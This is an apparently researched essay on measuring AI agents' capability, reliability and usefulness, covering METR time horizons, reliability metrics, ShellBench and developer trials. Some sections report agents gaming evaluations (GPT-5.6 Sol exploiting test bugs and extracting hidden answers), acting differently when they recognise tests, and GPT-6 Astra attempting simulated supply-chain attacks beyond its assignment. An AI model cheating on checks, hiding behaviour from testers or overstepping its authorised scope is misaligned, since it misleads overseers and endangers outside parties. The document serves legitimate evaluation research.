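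Tasks near a model's 50% horizon can differ widely in how often the model completes them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 would always complete could rely on it for those, much as the loan officer relied on a classifier that was only good at judging one group.

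### From a 50% horizon to a 98% horizon

In December 2025, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest it had measured at the time. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to recover the slope. Since 4 hours and 49 minutes is 289 minutes, 27/289 = (1/4)^(1/b), so b is about 0.58. The formula then gives a horizon for every other success rate:

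| Success rate | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours (extrapolated) |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 98% | about 22 seconds (extrapolated) |

The slope is so shallow that halving a task's length cuts the odds of failure by only about a third. Reducing failures from one in two to one in fifty requires a task almost 800 times shorter.

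The 22-second figure is too uncertain to treat as a measurement, because the shape of the curve at high success rates depends on very little data. The curve's formula implies that a capable model almost never fails a trivial task, so even occasional failures on such tasks flatten the whole curve. In a March 2026 analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Despite the better record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. If the 80% horizon went from 65 minutes to two hours, the formula would move the 98% horizon from under a minute to about eight minutes.

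A mistake in METR's fitting method also made every curve used for the December figures slightly too shallow. When METR corrected it on March 3, 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

The suite has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon, even with a better curve. In a note on the method's limits, one of the method's main authors at METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole suite contains. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them had a broken scoring program, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

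The calculation still shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that needs high reliability. The firm in the delegation model would start using the system, with review, at a success rate of 90%, and would stop reviewing at 97.8%. On Opus 4.5's curve, the system reaches these rates on tasks of about seven minutes and about half a minute. Even if the half-minute figure were too low by a factor of 20, the tasks would be only about ten minutes long, far short of the 50% horizon of about five hours. METR's author likewise says that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

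### How precise the horizons are

METR computes its margins of error by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, it ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The intervals widen for stronger models because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the model's upper limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours. METR already called the suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

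METR's March analysis also tried other reasonable choices for computing the horizons:

- **The curve.** Other curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- **The task lengths.** About 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.
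- **The public tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, in which case a handful of tasks can move the headline number by 40%.

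The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it moved to the larger 1.1 suite in January, and most of the new values fell within the earlier intervals. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time would stay the same, and systems would reach any given level one doubling time later. METR's author puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, but says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which works out to one doubling every three and a half months.

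Errors in the time estimates would matter more if they grew with task length. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, and older models failed nearly all of these tasks. If METR systematically misjudged how long they take, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the timings come from a very small, biased sample of people and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges the second problem. A program must be able to score the tasks, which leaves less room for judgment. The agent also never deals with other agents, rarely has to ration a scarce resource, and rarely faces serious consequences for a mistake.

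Witkin is right that nobody should read the graph as a forecast about jobs. His objection to the sample is less damaging to the claim that agents have improved quickly at well-specified software tasks, because unusually slow participants would lengthen every model's horizon by a similar factor. The horizon lengths are also specific to this kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to use a computer by looking at the screen.

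### Runs in which the agent cheats

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

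An invented example shows how much the scoring can matter. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves three honestly, fails four, and gets a passing score on three by cheating. If we use Opus 4.5's slope of 0.58 and work out the 50% horizon from these ten runs alone, we get:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | about 1.9 hours |
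| Leave them out | 43% | about 4.9 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60% | about 16 hours |

The horizon changes by a factor of more than eight, although the agent's behavior is the same. Because the slope is shallow, a modest change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

Someone deciding whether to delegate work should count cheating as failure, because the work didn't get done. This may underestimate capability, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the runs where the agent cheated assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting those runs as successes measures the ability to get a passing score by any means.

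All three treatments also depend on detecting the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Undetected cheating counts as a success. METR adds that the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. If a model cheats often, its time horizon therefore reflects its tendency to cheat, the tester's instructions and how well the testers detect cheating, as well as the capability that a time horizon is meant to measure.

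### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of its time-horizon plot on November 20, 2026. The accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure", covers the abilities of public models that matter for speeding up AI research and development. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

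METR had already begun using tasks from outside the old suite. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

In one of the judgment tasks in the November update, models design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR's staff to use it. In that case, the models have become more capable but no more useful for this job, because a design that nobody uses saves no work. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments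 and did worse than people.

Training probably explains much of the gap. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This works best when a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take months to confirm.

A METR author points out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so it is hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate how well models do in real work. Earlier METR research found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does. OpenAI's internal figures are consistent with this. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 35% of real research tasks of four to eight hours. In *The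 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

Judgment tasks avoid some of this bias, but trends are much harder to establish with them. Someone has to assess every result, and experts may disagree about whether a research idea is good. Matt Putz, a contributor to METR's update, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

### Tests based on paid work

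The time a task takes is also a poor guide to its value. METR's author notes that pay didn't correlate with the model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs. This is surprising, because one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and so be harder for a model, and he says he still doesn't know why it happened.

Other tests use work that people are paid to do. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects and measures how often reviewers find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. A model could do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index, because producing one good document from a clear brief is easier than delivering a complete project that a client would accept.

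OpenAI has since built an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said that the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A gain of 6.2 points doesn't tell a buyer how often the work is good enough to use. OpenAI also reported results on three other tests of professional work:

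| Test | Work | Scoring | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Assignments with several steps | Partial credit | 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about real spreadsheets and reports | Share of questions answered correctly on all five attempts | 62.5% |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Legal assignments based on several documents | Pass or fail, with zero for a material factual error | More than twice the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2 |

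A system's score depends at least as much on the scoring rule as on the work. If a system meets nine of the ten requirements in every assignment, it scores 90% with partial credit and zero under a rule that demands all ten. Which score is closer to the system's usefulness depends on how long it takes someone to find and fix the unmet requirement. If the problem is an invented citation in a legal document, finding it could mean checking every citation.

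Another weakness of the comparison on Agents' Last Exam is that OpenAI's model did all 122 tasks, while Fable's score covers only 113. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. If Fable averaged 50% on the other tasks, including those nine could raise or lower its overall score by up to 3.7 points, which is most of the 5.5-point gap between the two models.

OpenAI said that its model cost about 5% as much per task as Fable. But if a lawyer spends an hour checking an assignment, the lawyer's time is most of the bill whether the assignment costs $1 or $20 to run.

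### The expenditure horizon

METR has also proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a human can achieve the same amount of improvement. The budget covers labor, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments. The AI achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 documented steps. To estimate the cost of this work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

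METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, spending $10,000 would produce an improvement of about 4%.

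The result depends on the human rate of improvement per dollar, which METR calls very uncertain. Suppose a system quickly achieves a 1.5% improvement and then gets stuck. If people need $2,500 for each percent, the system's horizon is $3,750. If they need $5,000, the same performance gives a horizon of $7,500.

Of the tests discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring usefulness, because it includes an alternative and most of the costs. But a person working alone may not be the best alternative. The project's managers could let an AI find the easy improvements and pay people to find the difficult ones, which might work better than using either alone. They would also need someone to check all of the AI's ideas, because the speedrun's maintainer estimated that only about 70% of them could, in principle, go into the project.

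### From finishing a task to being useful

To see what a time horizon leaves out, suppose a programmer has a task that would take her T minutes. She gives it to an agent that succeeds with probability p, spends c minutes on instructions and checking, and does the task herself if the agent fails. Her expected time is c + (1 − p)T, so the agent saves her

pT − c

Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 289 minutes, so on average it saves its user time if she spends less than about 2 hours and 25 minutes on instructions and checking. If automated tests let her do both in ten minutes, she saves about two and a quarter hours. If she needs three hours to understand what the agent wrote, she loses about 35 minutes. A low success rate can therefore be good enough when failures are quick to spot, but the time horizon doesn't measure how long it takes to spot them.

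The formula assumes that she catches every failure and that failed attempts do no damage. It also assumes that she is as slow as the people METR timed, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers with little knowledge of the project. If she knows the code well enough to do the task in one hour, and the agent still succeeds half the time, it saves her at most 30 minutes on average, minus the time she spends on instructions and checking.

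METR's author says that researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand to turn a time horizon into an estimate of how much faster people work. They could get this from screen recordings or a coding tool's logs. A randomized trial would measure the overall effect directly. He also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Suppose an agent used to need ten interventions of six minutes each during a project. A better one needs only five, but its mistakes are more complicated and take 12 minutes each to fix, so the programmer still spends an hour on them.

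## Tests of reliability and conduct

An agent saves a programmer more time if she can predict its failures, because otherwise she has to check all its work. A single success rate doesn't show how predictable the failures are, so some researchers run each task several times, vary the conditions, and record whether the agent broke any rules.

### Repeated successes and clean records

Suppose an agent attempts each task three times and succeeds in 70% of its runs. If it has a 70% chance on every task and the runs are independent, it succeeds all three times on 0.7³, or about 34%, of the tasks. If it always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others, it succeeds all three times on 70% of them. If it always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 40% of the time, its success rate is still 70%, but it succeeds all three times on about 53% of the tasks.

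*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 100 everyday tasks for a personal assistant, with three attempts in each setting. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of single attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, compared with about 24% if its failures were independent. It failed all three on 24.9%, and the result changed between attempts on the remaining 26.3%. So most of its failures were on tasks it failed every time, but on about a quarter of tasks a user can't tell from one attempt how the next will go. Some of this variation comes from the grading. When an automated judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six of them received both a pass and a fail.

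A record without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, that chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 clean runs support 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A firm that gives the agent 10,000 jobs a month couldn't rule out 100 failures a month. The 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

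This calculation counts every run as separate evidence, which is wrong if the runs repeat the same tasks. Suppose the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 tasks, and the agent always passes or always fails any given task. The repeats add no information, and the upper bound is about 5%. Repeated runs reveal less about new tasks when an agent is more consistent. Even the 5% bound holds only for jobs like the ones in the test, and that similarity is one of the conditions for warranted trust.

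### Twelve measures of reliability

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result |
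| | Action types | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
| | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompts | How much survives when the user rephrases the request |
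| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which it breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

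Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, an agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. For discrimination, Rabanser and colleagues pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

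The overall reliability score is a plain average:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Consistency and robustness are themselves averages, while predictability is the Brier score alone. Safety has its own score, which is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall figure because an average could hide rare disasters. The safety score has a similar weakness. One agent in their results broke a rule on about 6% of tasks and still scored 0.97. Its violations had an average severity of 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is medium.

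Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times. It also did versions of the tasks in which another model had rewritten the request with typos and abbreviations, 20% of tool calls had faults, or dates and field names appeared in a new format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

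### What the results show

Over these two years, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. The improvement in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% for the 15 agents, but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The individual metrics are more informative than the overall score. Most agents coped well with failing tools but were more sensitive to a rephrased request, which is odd, since a human assistant would find the rephrasing easier to handle. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the tracker fails about one task in five and scores only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying the failures. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, the fifth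 highest of the 15, largely because it consistently fails.

The headline comparison is weaker than it looks because accuracy and reliability are on different scales. Even a poor agent can have a high reliability score, since it can earn points for failing consistently and for doing no worse when conditions change. Between the least and the most reliable agent in the tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These gains are 70% and 58% of the distance to a perfect score, so by this measure reliability still lags, but by much less. The finding that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors is less open to this objection because it compares only reliability scores.

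In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Reliability could also be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend were a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

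Another objection is that reliability won't matter once accuracy is high enough. A perfect agent is trivially consistent, and a firm might tolerate random failures in 1% of jobs. Rabanser and colleagues reply that in unsupervised, high-stakes work, the pattern of failures matters until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. Their tests are far too small to show whether an agent is that accurate. By the clean-record calculation, showing even 99.9% accuracy would take about 3,000 clean runs on varied tasks, and τ-bench has 26 tasks.

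Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should give different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users weight the metrics to suit the job. Their study used only one harness for each benchmark, and it set most models to their least random mode, which may make them look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings. An earlier version also gave zero for outcome consistency to any task with mixed results, so an agent with four successes in five runs got the same score as one with three. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the tracker uses the corrected formula.

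### Whether safety scores measure capability

If better scores on a safety test come only from better general ability, they don't show that anyone made the systems safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, derived a capability score for each of many models from standard benchmarks and found that results on many safety benchmarks followed it closely. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety. For example, a model may give fewer false answers because it knows more, without becoming more honest.

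The same check is possible with Princeton's tracker. Across the 15 agents, the correlations with accuracy are roughly:

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Compliance | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

The overall reliability score ranks agents much as accuracy does, although Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. The gains in reliability can still be small, because the correlation between the two doesn't depend on the size of the gains. In these data, ten more points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 more reliability.

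Much of the overlap with accuracy comes from predictability. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so the score rises whenever the agent gets more answers right. Consistency and robustness come closer to measuring something separate from accuracy.

A score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If a stronger model follows an airline's refund rules because it understands them better, the airline benefits. But such a score gives little evidence about propensity, such as whether the agent would still follow the rules when breaking them would help it finish the job.

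Some later evaluations report safety and capability separately for each agent. Singapore's AI safety institute recommends this in its work on whether agents leak data (Singapore AISI, 2026). An agent can complete a task and still share private information with the wrong people. An agent that fails at the task may look safe only because it never got far enough to leak anything. An overcautious agent can lose points for refusing legitimate requests, even though those refusals have nothing to do with data safety.

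### Correct results that break a safety rule

ShellBench applies both kinds of test to every run. Koc and colleagues built its tasks from more than ten million requests people made to personal assistants. For each task, the agent gets a folder of files (the median is 188), some of them outdated or contradictory. On 90 of the 100 tasks, an automated judge checks the result against a list of correctness and safety criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. In one task, the agent has to arrange a clinic appointment around a private calendar entry, and it breaks a safety rule if it mentions the entry in its reply to the clinic.

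Koc and colleagues ran 53,100 attempts. Apart from 11 that the judge could not resolve, they came out as follows:

| | Met every safety criterion | Failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness criterion | 23,552 | 2,589 |
| Failed a correctness criterion | 21,197 | 5,751 |

Of the attempts that did the work correctly, 9.9% broke a safety requirement. An agent that revealed the user's private information would still get full marks on a test that checked only whether the clinic got a suitable time. How much this matters depends on how much autonomy the agent has. If the user reads the reply before it goes out, she can delete the sentence in a few seconds and the agent has still been useful, but if the agent sends the reply itself, she can't take the information back.

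The rate of safety failures among correct attempts differs a lot between models, and differences in capability don't fully explain this. GPT-6 Astra failed a safety criterion in 6.5% of its correct attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 20.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 58.7% of all attempts, about three times as many as OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, but Gemini broke safety rules in more of its correct attempts (13.8% against 7.9%). Luna's rate may be lower partly because the few tasks it gets right offer fewer chances to break a rule.

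The 9.9% figure is much less certain than you would expect from the number of runs, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Human graders checked a sample of the judge's decisions and confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had reported. If the same share held for all 2,589 flagged attempts, about 1,500 would be real violations, or 6% of the correct attempts. But the graders also rejected 3 of the 84 safety passes they checked. Because each task has about four safety criteria, even that error rate could hide many violations.

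What counts as a safety failure is also debatable. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for someone to pick up a child from school, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails. Six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in this group can be failed by omission in this way, so they partly measure completeness. An agent that leaves no files also fails every criterion, including the safety ones. Singapore AISI describes the reverse problem, in which an agent looks safe because it did nothing.

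The correctness criteria can be just as strict. In a task about choosing a restaurant, agents picked the right one in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times, mostly because they didn't name the files they had relied on. An agent that recommended a closed restaurant would also have failed. The 29% pass rate greatly understates how useful the agents were to someone who only needs a recommendation, though the missing file names matter more to someone who has to check it.

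### Systems that recognize a test

Reliability tests don't show what a system is trying to do. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. To test conduct, testers put a system in situations where it could break a rule or exceed its instructions, and count how often it does. The result is informative about real use only if the system behaves much the same when it can tell it is being tested.

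Suppose a system breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, testers will see violations in only 0.5% of runs. If they see none in 300 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is about 10%, not 1%, because only about 30 of those runs show how the system behaves in use. If it recognizes every test, no number of clean runs can set an upper bound. Testers usually don't know how many tests the system recognized, so they don't know which bound applies. A system could behave this way without planning to deceive anyone, since it might have learned in training to be careful when a task looks like a test.

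Agents often have plenty of clues that they are being tested. When Princeton audited its GAIA harness, it found that some file paths contained the benchmark's name and that in many runs, agents had gone straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team has since fixed both problems. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described how an agent in an isolated test environment worked out which organization was running it, inferred who its human operator was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. This shows that an agent can recognize a test, but not that it will act differently as a result.

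Recognizing a simulation can also make a system look worse. The system might attack a target because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Neither a violation nor a clean record in a simulation therefore proves how the system would treat real people.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Tests of GPT-6 Astra's conduct produced results that appear to conflict. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show about its behavior elsewhere.

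UK AISI used harder situations. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes a test in which Astra faced cybersecurity challenges on which earlier attempts had failed and where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach any real network, but it tried to attack simulated software projects that had nothing to do with its assignment. On September 28, 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

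Both results can be right. Suppose Astra misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks and 29% of tempting ones, while Sol misbehaves in 2% and 6% (the rates for ordinary tasks are invented). Astra then misbehaves less often overall if fewer than about one task in 24 is tempting. OpenAI's coding tasks presumably contained few tempting situations, while UK AISI set out to create them. A company that uses Astra for routine coding should therefore give more weight to OpenAI's result. A company that leaves Astra unsupervised on a hard security problem with internet access should give more weight to UK AISI's, especially because a single successful attack could do more damage than many minor violations.

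The 29.2% figure also mixes propensity with capability. According to The Next Web, it counts runs in which the model completed an attack, and a weaker model may try and fail. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% for Astra and 16% for Sol would produce the reported figures with no difference in propensity. Separating propensity from capability would require a count of attempts. For assessing harm, though, the number of completed attacks matters more than which of the two explains it.

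UK AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's automated cyberattack filters switched off. This is a sensible way to learn about the model itself, but it measures the model's trustworthiness without one of its safeguards. Trustworthiness is a practical concern, since UK AISI has also disclosed that agents took unauthorized actions on real systems during a cyber test.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI has since dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. Failing such a test is usually stronger evidence than passing one, because a single confirmed violation shows that the model can behave that way, while a model with no recorded violations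 may still fail on rare occasions or may have recognized that it was being tested.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, but its release alone doesn't show that the problem went away. To find out, somebody would have to run the same tests on both models, preferably tests that OpenAI had not used to train either of them. If OpenAI had used the tests to train the newer model, a better score could mean only that it had learned how to behave in them.

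## Randomized trials of usefulness

A programmer who fixes a bug with an agent's help can't know how long she would have needed without it, because she fixes each bug only once. Comparing the tasks she gave the agent with the tasks she did by hand doesn't help much, because she chose which were which. If she gave it the easy ones, they would have gone faster anyway.

A randomized controlled trial solves this problem by randomly assigning who gets the system, or which tasks they can use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in their results estimates the system's uplift, the change in performance that access to it causes. This comes close to measuring usefulness directly, because the control group shows what people achieve with the alternative. If the trial measures total working time, it also counts the time people spend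 checking and correcting the system's output.

### METR's 2025 trial with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They worked on public software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

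Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

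Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The simple ratio of average times gave 34%, but by chance the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, and METR used the developers' forecasts to correct for this. Almost everyone had expected the opposite result:

| | Change in time with AI | Time with AI for a task that takes 60 minutes without it |
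|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | about 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | about 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | about 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | about 71 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both groups. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and experience barely corrected them. A developer who spends 71 minutes on a task and believes AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken 89 minutes without AI. It would really have taken 60, but nothing in her working day would reveal the mistake.

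The developers could always ignore the AI, so if it slowed them down, they must have used it on tasks where it didn't save time. Either they misjudged when it would help, or they wanted something other than speed. Some did say that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

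Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information that nobody had written down. They warn that the trial was too small to test these separately. They also say AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

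A larger set of trials found a gain. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with access to an AI code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks, or about 21% less time per task if the tasks were the same size. But Becker and colleagues point out that some measures of output can rise without any gain in productivity, for example if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define the tasks before the coin flip.

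The results conflict less than they seem to, because the larger gains went to less experienced developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports little or no measurable speedup for senior developers who knew their code. An expert working on her own code already does very well without AI, so the same tool helps her less than it would help a newcomer.

### Developers who would not work without AI

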